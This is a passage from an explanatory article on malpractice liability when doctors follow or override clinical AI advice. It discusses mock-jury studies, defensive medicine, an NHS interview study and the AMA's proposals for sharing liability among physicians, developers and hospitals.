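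Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, which could weaken these effects. In the study, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so the results can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice.

In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or nonstandard care, and harm followed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the US experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice, but notes that this may not be true in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability.

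### Why doctors might accept advice they doubt

Suppose a radiologist orders a second scan whenever the expected cost of losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed exceeds the cost of the scan. In the mock-jury figures, an AI warning raises the chance of losing such a lawsuit from 56% to 73%, a relative increase of about 30%. A radiologist whose threshold for ordering the scan was a 2% chance of a bleed would therefore lower it to about 1.5%, even if the AI's reasons were unconvincing.

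The explanation makes no difference to this calculation. A radiologist might read every word of it and reasonably conclude that the AI has mistaken an artefact for blood. But if the patient does have a bleed, the record will show that the AI gave a warning and the radiologist dismissed it. Brown University quotes Bernstein as saying that missing an abnormality that AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing one without AI. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans that raise costs and make patients anxious.

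The pressure on the doctor choosing an antibiotic would be similar. If the doctor rejects ceftriaxone and the patient reacts badly to the alternative, a lawyer can ask why the doctor ignored the software. If the doctor accepts it and the patient gets worse, the doctor can say that the choice followed both the software and common practice. That defence is weaker if the old culture was easy to find, so fear of a lawsuit can also be a reason to check. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, although Bettelheim questions whether doctors have time to do it.

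In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an interview study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They knew the patient's history and had earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray. But the NHS covers negligence claims against its hospital doctors, so they may have less to fear than American radiologists. The interviews also don't show whether the radiologists overrode the software in the right cases.

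### Who should be responsible?

Some argue that the clinician must remain the final check, because a clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and notice things that never reached the record. Responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to look. The American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the US, accepts part of this argument. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI that supports care from the practice of medicine.

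Making the doctor the final check can also protect the developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The clinician's check can therefore both help exempt software from device regulation and protect its developer when a patient sues.

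The opposing position is that developers and hospitals should take more responsibility, because the doctor's check is unreliable and sometimes impossible. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. It wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and hospitals to be responsible for errors by products they require doctors to use. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, as happened in the ceftriaxone case. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets contract clauses about who covers the vendor's legal costs.

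The AMA represents the people this protection would benefit, but others share some of its views. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring their systems' performance. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

The phrase "as intended" could matter a great deal, because the maker of an exempt program must intend doctors to review the basis of its recommendations. The maker's lawyers could argue that a doctor who skimmed the output didn't use the program as intended. The proposed protection might then not apply when a doctor hasn't checked the output properly.

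Responsibility could instead depend on who was best placed to prevent the error. In the ceftriaxone case, the hospital could have connected its system to the other clinic's laboratory, and the developer could have shown which records the software had searched. Either change would help every later patient, while a doctor has to repeat the search for each one. But a doctor who opened the old culture result and prescribed ceftriaxone anyway would have little reason to blame the hospital or the developer.
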